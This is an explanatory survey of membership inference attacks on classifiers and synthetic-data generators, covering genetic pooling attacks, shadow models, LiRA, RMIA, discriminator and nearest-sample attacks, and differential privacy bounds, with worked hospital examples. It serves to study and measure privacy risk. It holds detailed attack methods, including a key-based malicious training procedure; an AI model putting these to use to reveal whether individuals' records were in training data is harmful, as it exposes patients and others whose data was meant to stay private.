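# Membership inference attacks on generative models and the privacy of synthetic data

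## The membership question and how an attack is scored

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record, which the attacker already has, was in the data used to build a statistical model. Researchers first asked this about published statistics, later about classifiers (models that assign records to categories), and then about generators, which produce new records resembling the real ones in their training data. Organisations use generators to make synthetic data, which they share in place of data they cannot release.

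A hospital might have a table of 1,000 patient records, one row per patient, with columns such as age, postcode, diagnosis and length of stay. It wants outside researchers to work with the table but cannot share the rows, so it trains a generator on them and publishes 1,000 synthetic rows. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, describe two steps: a training algorithm turns the real dataset into a model of the joint distribution of the columns, and the data holder then draws rows from that model. In the simplest generator they tested, training counts how often each value occurs in each column, and a synthetic row is a set of independent draws, one per column. A Bayesian network also preserves some of the dependence between columns. In neural generators, such as generative adversarial networks, nobody chooses in advance which patterns are preserved. All of these models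 are approximations, and the hospital cannot be sure beforehand which features of its 1,000 patients the synthetic data will preserve.

Health bodies already publish synthetic patient data. *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* lists several examples, including accident and emergency data from NHS England and a synthetic version of the Dutch cancer registry. The usual argument that such data is safe is that no synthetic row belongs to a real patient. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre said that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible", a claim that Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) quote and reject in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, screened papers from three large machine learning conferences and found the same assumption there. Of the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic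 data, only a small minority backed their privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. The screen was automatic and based on wording, so it measures how researchers argue but not how much the datasets leak. Measuring leakage requires specifying an attacker and a test that the attacker can pass or fail.

Whether membership is worth hiding depends on how the hospital chose its 1,000 patients. An attacker who finds a neighbour among them learns very little if they are a random sample of all the hospital's patients, but learns the neighbour's diagnosis if they are the patients of an HIV clinic, because membership reveals whatever all the records share (the example is from *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*). *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a model built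 from the clinical records of people with one disease.

### The genetic origin

The first such attack came out of forensic genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to decide whether a given person's DNA was present in a sample mixed from many people. They used SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each position a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which makes a personal frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1. The mixture has some frequency in between, and so does the general population. For each position they computed

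D = |person − population| − |person − mixture|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the population.

Suppose the variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the population, and one person with two copies joins 999 others in a mixture. The mixture's frequency moves to 0.5005, and D is 0.0005. Chance differences between the mixture and the population are much larger than this, so a single position is useless by itself. But a contributor shifts the mixture slightly towards their own genotype at every position, so their D values add up over hundreds of thousands of positions, while an outsider's tend to cancel. The test statistic is the average of D divided by its standard error. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues identified every contributor with no false positives. In two-person mixtures they also flagged contributors' close relatives.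 They pointed out that studies linking genes to disease routinely published the same kind of pooled frequencies, on the assumption that pooling hid the participants.

The US National Institutes of Health took its pooled files off the open web on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper's publication date. According to the NIH (2008) fact sheet, an attacker would need a dense genetic profile of the target, with at least 10,000 SNPs, and would learn only that the target was in a particular group, such as the disease group or the control group.

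In *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, Visscher and Hill (2009) then worked out when the attack can succeed. Its power grows with the ratio of independent markers to people in the pool. To detect 80% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, an attacker needs about six times as many markers as people. Visscher and Hill also found that the original test did not control its false positive rate. In simulations with a reference sample of 100 people and a study of 1,000, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% flagged 99% of nonparticipants as members.

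If the hospital published only the averages of thirty independent yes/no columns, the ratio would be 0.03, and those averages would reveal almost nothing about a typical patient. Synthetic rows can also reveal combinations of values and rare entries, so the genetic result does not show whether the hospital's synthetic data would expose patients. Ten years later, NIH reopened access to most of the genetic data but kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) reported no known case of anyone matching a person to a study this way outside research meant to show that it could happen. That is some evidence that the risk is low in practice, though perhaps not much, since a successful match may leave no trace.

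### The membership game

Stadler and colleagues turned the question into a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the part of the hospital.

1. The attacker picks a target record, say that of a 97-year-old with a rare diagnosis, and shows it to the challenger.
2. The challenger draws 999 other records at random from the population.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the target becomes the thousandth record. On tails, another random person does.
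4. The challenger trains the generator on the 1,000 records and draws 1,000 synthetic rows from it.
5. The attacker receives the synthetic rows and guesses "in" or "out".

When the coin lands tails, a stand-in replaces the target, so the real dataset has 1,000 records either way and its size doesn't reveal whether the target is in it. In the full version, the challenger sometimes hands over the real data instead of the synthetic data. The attacker can then look the target up and always wins, which gives a baseline for measuring how much protection the synthetic data adds.

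An attacker can win a single round by luck, so an evaluator plays many rounds with the same target, each with new companions, a newly trained model and new synthetic rows. The success rate then measures how well the attack works on that one target, averaged over the datasets it might have been part of. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, show that the rate measures something different if the evaluator also keeps the 999 companions fixed, or picks a new target each round and so averages over people.

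### Scoring the guesses

Attackers usually compute a score that is higher when a record seems more likely to be "in", and they answer "in" when the score passes some threshold. Here are invented scores from ten rounds.

| Round type | Attacker's scores |
|---|---|
| Target in the data | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45, 0.30 |
| Target left out | 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the attacker says "in" in three of the five rounds where that is correct, a true positive rate of 0.6, and in one of the five where it is wrong, a false positive rate of 0.2. The advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.4. Because the coin is fair, the advantage also equals twice the share of correct guesses minus one. Here seven of the ten guesses are correct, and 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always guessing correctly gives 1.

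The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "in" round scores above a randomly chosen "out" round. The table holds 25 such pairs, and the "in" round scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.72, where 0.5 would be guessing. (The name stands for "area under the curve", the curve being the plot of true against false positive rates at every threshold.)

An attacker who must avoid all false accusations has to set the threshold above 0.85, and then finds one member in five. This is the third measure, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should report it at false positive rates of 0.1% or lower. The paper compares two hypothetical attackers. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everybody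 else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy and therefore the same advantage of 0.001, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is of no practical use. Measuring a 0.1% error rate takes thousands of rounds or test records, so ten rounds are too few. None of the three measures accounts for the base rate, which is the share of members among the people an attacker might plausibly test.

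### What the attacker has to work with

The same generator can look safe against one attacker and leaky against another who has more to go on. There are four levels of access:

- The synthetic data only. The attacker downloads the hospital's file and compares the target with it.
- Auxiliary data as well, meaning real records from the same population, perhaps from a neighbouring hospital. An attacker who also knows the training algorithm can rerun it on these records. The attacker in Stadler and colleagues' experiments knew the algorithm and the sizes of both datasets, and held 10,000 reference records, but saw only one synthetic dataset at a time.
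- Queries to the model. The hospital or its software supplier offers an interface, and the attacker can draw any number of rows or ask for rows with chosen attributes.
- The model's weights. The attacker has the trained generator itself and can examine how it treats the target record.

Researchers usually call the first level "no-box" and the last "white-box", but "black-box" has no settled meaning. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an attacker who can run the generator on their own datasets, while Ganev and De Cristofaro use it for access to the trained model through an interface.

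Researchers disagree somewhat about which level of access is realistic. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, favour attacks that need only the released data, with or without auxiliary data, because data holders seldom disclose their models. Ganev and De Cristofaro reply, in effect, that this describes the products of 2018 to 2022, and that newer ones offer interactive access to the generator. Both positions seem right, but for different releases. A hospital that posts one file faces attackers who have that file and perhaps auxiliary data. If it opens an interface to the generator, it also has to consider attackers who can query it.

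*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on synthetic bank data that gives an idea of how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker. Contestants attacked diffusion models, a type of neural generator, each trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. The organisers ranked entries by true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 10% of members. On single tables, the best entry found 46% of members with the weights and 25% without them, for advantages of 0.36 and 0.15 at that threshold. Even contestants without the weights had more help than the public would, since the organisers gave everyone thirty practice models with the membership answers. The 10% false positive rate is also a hundred times looser than the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues have in mind.

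### A limit on every attack

Each of these scores describes one attacker, and a better one may come along. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits all of them at once. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible releases,

P(release from the first dataset is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(release from the second is in S) + δ.

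The number ε sets how much the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Designers usually meet the condition by adding random noise during training.

The limit on attacks follows in one step. Let S be all the releases to which a given attacker would answer "in". With the target in the data, the chance of landing in S is the attacker's true positive rate, and with the target left out it is the false positive rate. So

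true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

This holds whatever the other 999 records are, even if the attacker knows all of them. The game above swaps one record for another, so ε must be defined for swaps. Some definitions count only additions and deletions, which makes a swap two changes. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate can be at most 0.27%, or fewer than three in every thousand members.

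The inequality also caps the advantage. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) derives a cap of about 1 − e^(−ε), or 0.63 at ε = 1. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a tighter cap of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1. No general cap can be lower, because some procedures reach this one. A direct promise to keep the advantage below, say, 0.10 limits the advantage more tightly, but it can protect less at low false positive rates. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) notes that such a promise, taken alone, allows a true positive rate of 10.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is more than thirty times what ε = 1 allows at the same point.

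Differential privacy also holds whatever is done to the output afterwards. If the hospital trains its generator this way, it can publish a million rows, or the weights, and the limit stays the same. For someone who sees only one synthetic file, the true risk is probably lower, as Houssiau and colleagues note, because drawing rows at random adds noise that the calculation leaves out. Differential privacy does reduce accuracy. Stadler and colleagues found that differentially private generators protected unusual patients but made the data significantly less useful. Auditors also use the inequality to put a lower bound on ε, since an attack that reliably beats the limit proves that the real ε is larger than the hospital stated.

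## Membership attacks on classifiers

Suppose the hospital trains a classifier instead of a generator and lets outside doctors use it. A doctor submits a patient's record, and the classifier returns a probability for each of 100 procedures the patient might need. An attacker can also submit the target record. If the attacker knows which procedure the patient had, the classifier's probability for that procedure is a score for that record.

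The score carries information about membership because a model tends to have lower error on the records it was trained on. The usual measure of error is the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. A model is overfitted when it does much better on its training records than on new ones, and the difference is called the generalisation gap.

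### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the attack to classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Several of their targets were models built by Google's and Amazon's machine learning services, where a customer uploads a dataset and gets back an interface to a model of undisclosed type. An attacker can query such a model but has no examples of how it responds to members, because the training data is private. Shokri and colleagues therefore built shadow models, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker chose. The procedure has five steps.

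1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and divides them into a training set and a test set of equal size.
2. The attacker uploads the training set to the same service, which returns a shadow model. Repeating this with other samples gives more of them (20 for one dataset, 10 for another).
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in", then does the same with its test records and labels those "out".
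4. The attacker trains an attack model, itself a classifier, to tell the two kinds of output apart. There is one attack model for each class that the target model can predict.
5. The attacker submits the target record to the real model and passes the output to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues attacked models that sorted shoppers into 100 shopping styles. Each model was trained on the records of 10,000 shoppers, with 600 yes/no columns for products bought. Half the records they tested were members, so random accusations of membership would be correct 50% of the time. For the typical class, 94% of accusations were correct against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default setting, and the attack found nearly all the members. They also attacked a Google model that predicted the main procedure for hospital patients in Texas. More than 60% of accusations were correct for most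 of the 100 procedures, and more than 85% were correct for over 20 of them.

The attacker may not need real records. Shokri and colleagues started from a random record, changed some columns at random, and kept a change whenever it made the target model more confident. After about 156 queries, this usually produced a record realistic enough to train shadow models on. Against Google's shopping model, 90% of the records the attack identified as members were members, although it now found only about half of all members.

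The attack failed on some models. Against a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, 50.3% of the records the attack labelled as training data were in fact training data. That model had almost no generalisation gap, and because it had only two classes, its output was in effect a single number. The result was nearly the same (50.5%) on the shopping data when the task had two classes instead of 100.

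### One threshold for every record

Training shadow models takes a lot of computation, and Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can often do without them. Their simplest attacker submits the target record once and guesses that it was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. The true positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false positive rate is its accuracy on new data. The attacker's advantage, which is the difference between these rates, therefore equals the generalisation gap. Google's shopping model correctly classified 99.9% of its training records and 65.6% of new ones, which would give this attacker an advantage of about 0.34.

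That result also explains what Shokri and colleagues found when they tested defences. They made a model of the shopping data return only its predicted label, with no probabilities, and the attack was still right 66% of the time. The model's accuracy on new records was also 66%. If the model was right about nearly all its training records, the simple attacker would score about 67%.

A slightly better attacker guesses that a record was in the training set when the model's loss on it is below the average training loss, a number that developers often publish. Yeom and colleagues compared this rule with the published results for shadow models on two standard sets of small photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photograph, 87% of the records the rule labeled as members were members, against more than 99% with shadow models. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the figures were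 69% for the rule and 72 to 74% for shadow models. The rule needs one query per record and no training.

Overfitting is enough to make a model leak, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training procedure that adds a few extra records for each real one, with inputs and labels computed from the real record and a secret key. An attacker with the key can compute the same inputs for any target and check whether the model returns the expected labels. On handwritten digits, the altered network lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and had almost no generalisation gap, yet the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9. This case is contrived because the supplier of the training software has to cooperate with the attacker. But in ordinary models too, a larger gap doesn't always mean more leakage. One of Amazon's shopping models had a gap of about 50 points and leaked less than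 Google's, which had a gap of 34 points.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues tested the loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy on new images. The threshold identified membership correctly 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker is most confident of membership, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The threshold could therefore reliably identify some non-members, but not members.

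The trouble is that records differ in difficulty. A clear photograph of a typical ship has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a low loss proves little. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, instead asks whether the loss is low for that particular record. The attacker trains shadow models, half of them on data that includes the target record and half on data that leaves it out. Each shadow model gives some probability p to the target's correct label, which the attacker converts to

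φ = log(p / (1 − p)).

This spreads probabilities near 1 along an open-ended scale, on which they roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The attacker works out the mean and standard deviation of φ for the "in" models and again for the "out" models, then queries the real model and gets φ_obs. The score is

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of the normal curve with that mean and variance. A large Λ means that the real model behaves more like the models that trained on the record. The choice of a ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of 1933, which states that no test with the same false positive rate finds more members than a threshold on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes a normal curve.

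Take a patient with an unusual combination of diagnoses. Suppose φ averages 4 in models that trained on the record and 2 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The hospital's model gives 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 98.9%. That is 0.5 from the first mean and 2.5 from the second, so

Λ = e^((2.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

For a routine patient, the means might be 6 and 5.9. If the model gives 6, a probability of 99.8%, the ratio is e^(0.1²/2), or 1.005, so the attacker learns almost nothing. An attack that used a single loss threshold would instead rank the routine patient as the more likely member, because that patient has the lower loss (0.002 against 0.011).

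A likelihood ratio of 20 makes membership 95% likely if the attacker began with even odds, but about 17% likely if only one candidate in a hundred is a member.

Carlini and colleagues ran the older attacks and LiRA on the same classifiers, with 256 shadow models:

| Attack | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 | Share of all guesses correct, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
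| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shadow models with an attack classifier | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

The three attacks differ mainly in how many members each can identify with few false accusations, though they look similar in the last column. Comparing each record with its own shadow scores raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 0 to 1.7%, and the φ scale and the normal curve raised it to 5.6%. The rest of the gain came from also querying mirrored and shifted copies of the image. The fitted curve helps because it can estimate false positive rates below 1 in 128, the lowest rate an attacker can measure by counting how many of 128 "out" scores exceed the observed one.

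LiRA works without exact knowledge of the target model. Shadow models trained on entirely separate images worked just as well, and in one test a wrong guess about the network's design lowered the true positive rate only from 5% to 4%. Training the shadow models on images from a different source weakened the attack. The records that LiRA exposed tended to be outliers. When Carlini and colleagues inserted images with random, mostly wrong labels into the training data, the attack detected them far more easily than ordinary images.

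### One set of shadow models for many targets

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of the dataset, so any given record is in the training data of about 128 models and absent from the rest. The same model can be an "in" model for one record and an "out" model for another, which lets one set of models serve for attacks on every record. Training 256 models to attack one person would rarely be worthwhile, and training a separate set for each record in a dataset of 50,000 would take 12.8 million runs. At six minutes per CIFAR-10 model, the shared set takes a little over a day of computing.

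Sharing shadow models works because the attacker can query every model about every record separately. A patient's score depends mainly on that patient's record and on whether the model trained on it. The other 25,000 or so training records also affect the score, but they vary at random from one shadow model to another, and the standard deviations in the formula already account for this variation.

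The attacker must know the targets in advance, because testing anyone else requires training new "in" models. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed an offline version, which uses only "out" models and measures how unlikely the observed score would be for a non-member. In their tests, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the original attack at a 0.1% false positive rate. Later tests have produced less favorable results.

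### Cheaper attacks and better-trained models

Much of the work since LiRA has tried to get similar results from fewer shadow models. The best-known successor is RMIA, introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023). For the target record, the attacker computes the ratio of the real model's probability for the correct label to the average probability across a few shadow models. If the real model gives 0.9 and the shadow models average 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. The attacker then computes this ratio for many random records from the population. In the simplest version, the score is the share of those records whose ratio is no higher than the target's. With a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, RMIA had an AUC at least 25% higher than LiRA's.

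Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA is stronger than LiRA however many shadow models the attacker trains. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, conclude from later comparisons that LiRA finds more members at very low false positive rates once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. LiRA remains the usual baseline, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). The choice between the two attacks seems to depend mostly on how many models the attacker can train.

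The change in targets is perhaps more important. Jebreel and Sánchez attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with 256 shadow models and varied only how carefully the developer had trained the target. With the original LiRA set-up, the attack found 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images, cut this to 2.7%. Starting from a network already trained on a large public image collection cut it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. The offline version of the attack did much worse than in the original tests, finding only 3.3% of members even in the first setting.

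This seems to conflict with Carlini and colleagues, who found that more accurate CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack, and that one model could leak a hundred times as much as another with the same accuracy gap. Jebreel and Sánchez partly explain this by arguing that accuracy is too coarse a measure. Their first model had an accuracy gap of only six points, but its average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images. That ratio was below 2 in the better-trained models. Across their experiments, the ratio closely tracked LiRA's success, and a developer can compute it without running an attack.

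They also set LiRA's threshold from the shadow models alone, as a real attacker would have to, and assumed that 1% of candidates were members. At the strictest setting, about 95% of the images LiRA flagged as members were correct on average for the first CIFAR-10 model, but only 67% and 49% for the two better-trained ones. Over twelve repetitions that differed only in their random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time, though its ranking of images from most to least exposed was steadier.

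On the shopping data, attack success depends heavily on the target model. Shokri and colleagues trained on 10,000 shoppers, and even their best model, which had extra protection against overfitting, classified only 72% of new shoppers correctly. Jebreel and Sánchez trained on roughly 100,000, with strong measures against overfitting, and reached 93%. Against their model, LiRA identified 0.8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is still eight times what guessing would find. A well-trained classifier is therefore harder to attack but not necessarily safe.

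Very large models are even harder to attack. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, so an attacker can compute its loss on a text, much as with a classifier. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters, training the shadow models on more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

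Part of the reason is probably that each record has less influence in a larger dataset. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) derived that, for a simplified classifier at a fixed false positive rate, the attacker's advantage falls with the square root of the number of training records per class, so four times as many records halve it. In their experiments, image classifiers adapted from large pretrained networks followed a similar pattern. The advantage fell more slowly for the most exposed record, and they extrapolated that protecting such records adequately would take an extremely large dataset. A hospital could therefore add enough patients to make the typical one hard to detect and still expose a 97-year-old with a rare diagnosis.

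## Why generators are harder to attack one record at a time

An attacker who suspects that a hospital trained its classifier on a 97-year-old patient's record can submit the record and get a score back. If the hospital publishes 1,000 synthetic rows instead, the attacker has nothing to submit the record to. The file is the same whichever patient the attacker has in mind, and probably none of its rows matches hers. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) published the first membership attacks on generators in *LOGAN* and expected them to be harder than attacks on classifiers for this reason. They wrote that a classifier's confidence can reveal overfitting, but with a generator "there is no such signal".

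Her record did change the probability that the generator gives to each possible row. A table with thirty yes/no columns allows about a billion different rows. Training on one more patient makes rows like hers slightly more likely and shifts column averages and correlations by tiny amounts. Her influence is spread thinly across all the possible rows, and the file's 1,000 rows are a small sample of them. The attacker also has to decide which rows count as "like hers". A shared rare diagnosis should probably count for more than a shared common one, but the attacker can't tell from the file how much more. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) add in *GAN-Leaks* that some neural generators fail to produce certain kinds of record at all, in which case the file may contain nothing near the target.

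### How sampling hides a record

Suppose an attacker calls a synthetic row a near-match if it has the target's diagnosis and an age within two years of hers. Suppose also that each synthetic row has a 0.0010 chance of being a near-match if she was not in the training data, and a 0.0015 chance if she was. To learn whether she was in the training data, the attacker has to infer which probability applies from the number of near-matches in the file. With 1,000 rows, the expected number is 1.0 if she was not in the training data and 1.5 if she was.

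| Near-matches in 1,000 rows | Chance if she is out | Chance if she is in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 22.3% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 25.1% |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 19.1% |

The best rule based on the count is to answer "in" when there are two or more near-matches, because those counts are more likely if her record was in the training data than if it wasn't. This gives a true positive rate of 44% and a false positive rate of 26%, for an advantage of 0.18. An attacker who has to keep the false positive rate below 0.1% must require at least six near-matches, and will find fewer than one member in 200.

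More rows help the attacker because the gap between the two expected counts grows in proportion to the number of rows, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

| Rows available | Expected near-matches, out and in | Answer "in" from | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 and 1.5 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 10 and 15 | 13 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 100 and 150 | 124 | 0.98 |

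Real attackers are worse off than this, because they do not know the two probabilities. The chance of a near-match without her record depends on who the other 999 patients are. If the hospital happens to have treated several people of her age with the same diagnosis, the chance could be 0.0015 without her. A longer file lets the attacker estimate the probability more precisely, but not tell whether her record is the reason it is high. To tell, the attacker has to estimate what the generator would have produced without her record. For classifiers, LiRA does this with shadow models. With synthetic data, an attacker can compare how densely synthetic and reference records cluster around the target, or train shadow generators with and without the target, as Stadler and colleagues did.

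### Scoring with a discriminator

Hayes and colleagues replaced the missing score with one from a discriminator. They attacked generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator is trained on both real and generated images, and it returns the probability that a given image is real. It therefore learns directly from the training records and can score any record.

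An attacker who has the whole GAN runs every candidate image through the discriminator, ranks the images by score and labels the top n as members, where n is the size of the training set. An attacker without the model samples images from the target generator, trains a new GAN on them as if they were real data, and ranks the candidates with the new discriminator. This second attack is meant to work when the target generator has overfitted, because its images would then carry traces of its training data that the new discriminator can detect.

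The table gives the share of the images that each attacker named as members and that really were members.

| Attacker | Faces | CIFAR-10 photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Uses the GAN's own discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Trains a copy on generated images | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Trains a copy and knows the membership of up to 30% of records | 60% | 58% | 81% |

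These results come from conditions that favour the attacker. Hayes and colleagues trained on 1,323 faces and 6,000 photographs, small sets for such networks. The copy needed about 1.6 million generated images, or more than a thousand for each training face. The retina result is harder to interpret. The training set contained the scans with moderate to severe disease, which make up about a fifth of the collection. If the remaining scans served as the non-members, as the 20% guessing rate suggests, an attacker could do well partly by recognising disease.

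The discriminator was also of little use against BEGAN, a GAN of a different design, identifying only 19% of the training records on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Counting near samples

Hayes and colleagues also tried something simpler, which was to rank candidates by their average distance to the generated images. It did no better than guessing. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, got further by ignoring every sample except the nearest ones. Their Monte Carlo attack needs only samples g₁ to gₙ from the generator, and gives a candidate x the score

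f(x) = (number of samples within distance ε of x) / n.

This is the near-match count from the example above. To set ε, the attacker finds the distance from each candidate to its nearest sample and takes the median, so half the candidates have at least one sample within that distance. For images, the attack worked best when it reduced each picture to a few dozen summary numbers before measuring distance.

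A smaller ε makes the neighbourhood more specific to the target, but fewer samples fall into it, so the attacker needs many more samples. When Hilprecht and colleagues set ε to cover the nearest 10% of all candidate–sample pairs, accuracy stopped improving at 3,000 samples. When they set it to cover the nearest 0.1%, accuracy was higher and still rising at a million samples.

Their second attack works only on variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a record into a short code with some randomness, and a decoder, which rebuilds the record from the code. Because the model is trained to rebuild its training records accurately, it tends to rebuild them better than new ones. An attacker with the full model encodes and decodes the target many times and uses the negative of the average error as the score. This error is a per-record loss, like the one an attacker can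 get from a classifier. The attack was the strongest of those they ran on VAEs.

For each test, Hilprecht and colleagues took 100 members and 100 non-members and labelled the 100 highest-scoring records as members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Target model | Attack | Single records | Sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 6,000 handwritten digits | Reconstruction | 70.1% | 100% |
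| VAE, 6,000 handwritten digits | Monte Carlo | 59.9% | 99.8% |
| VAE, 24,000 handwritten digits | Monte Carlo | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| VAE, 6,000 pictures of clothing | Monte Carlo | 54.3% | 90.0% |
| GAN, 6,000 pictures of clothing | Monte Carlo | 51.6% | 70.0% |

The Monte Carlo attacker drew a million samples in each case. Even so, the attack on single records was weak, and four times as much training data made it little better than guessing. When the attacker had only samples, the GANs leaked less than the VAEs, although the GANs produced sharper images.

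### Asking about a set of records

The last column of the table covers a regulator who tests a set of records, rather than an attacker who tests one. Google DeepMind had used patient records from the UK's National Health Service without an appropriate legal basis, and Hilprecht and colleagues wanted a way to show that a developer had trained a model on a particular dataset. Their regulator has two sets of 100 records, knows that one of them came from the training data, and has to say which. The regulator scores all 200 records and picks the set with more of the 100 highest scores.

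Pooling helps for the same reason that Homer and colleagues could identify a person from many weak genetic markers. With 59.9% accuracy on individual digit images, about 60 of the top 100 scores belong to the true set. If the records behave independently, this count has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so it drops below 50 about once in 500 tests. With 51.6% accuracy, the same calculation gives the regulator a success rate of about 68%, close to the 70% that Hilprecht and colleagues measured. The regulator's higher success rate therefore comes from adding up a hundred weak signals and doesn't require a stronger signal in any record.

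The test gives the regulator one answer for the whole set and nothing more about any individual. For a patient worried about a curious neighbour, the relevant figure is still the 51.6% for single records, unless the neighbour has a whole list of patients who must all be in or all be out. The test also assumes that exactly one of the two sets came from the training data and that both come from the same population. A real regulator would have a suspect dataset, perhaps from one hospital, and would have to find a comparison set. If that set came from another hospital, the scores could differ for reasons unrelated to training. Hilprecht and colleagues suggest repeating the test on different subsets, but this removes only chance differences, not that bias. The approach seems better suited to auditing a company than to measuring the risk a release poses to each patient, although the two tasks are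 more alike when one person has many rows, as a bank customer does.

### The distance to the best reconstruction

Chen and colleagues replaced the count with a single distance. Their attacker looks for the generator output closest to the target record, which they call its best reconstruction, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the distance is small. An attacker who has only samples uses the nearest one. An attacker who can choose the generator's random inputs can search for those that produce the closest output. Access to the weights lets the attacker use gradients, which makes this search faster and more accurate.

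Some records are hard for any generator to reproduce. A face at an odd angle in bad light will be far from the generator's closest output even if it was in the training data, and a plain portrait will have a small distance without having been a member. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by training a reference generator on related but separate data and subtracting its distance to the record from the target generator's distance. LiRA similarly compares a record's score with that record's scores under shadow models, but this correction uses a single reference model. In an attack with access to one GAN's weights, the correction raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68.

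Their main results are for generators trained on 20,000 pictures of celebrities. The values are AUCs, and the last row shows results for the earlier attacks of Hayes et al. and Hilprecht et al.

| What the attacker has | GAN (PGGAN) | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 generated images | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Control over the random input | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| The generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| The whole model, with discriminator or encoder | 0.91 | 0.90 |

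Increasing the number of generated images from 20,000 to 100,000 raised the AUC for the GAN only from 0.54 to 0.55, so sampling noise was not what limited the attacker in this case. With 20,000 training images, each one probably had too little effect on the generated images near it to show up in this distance.

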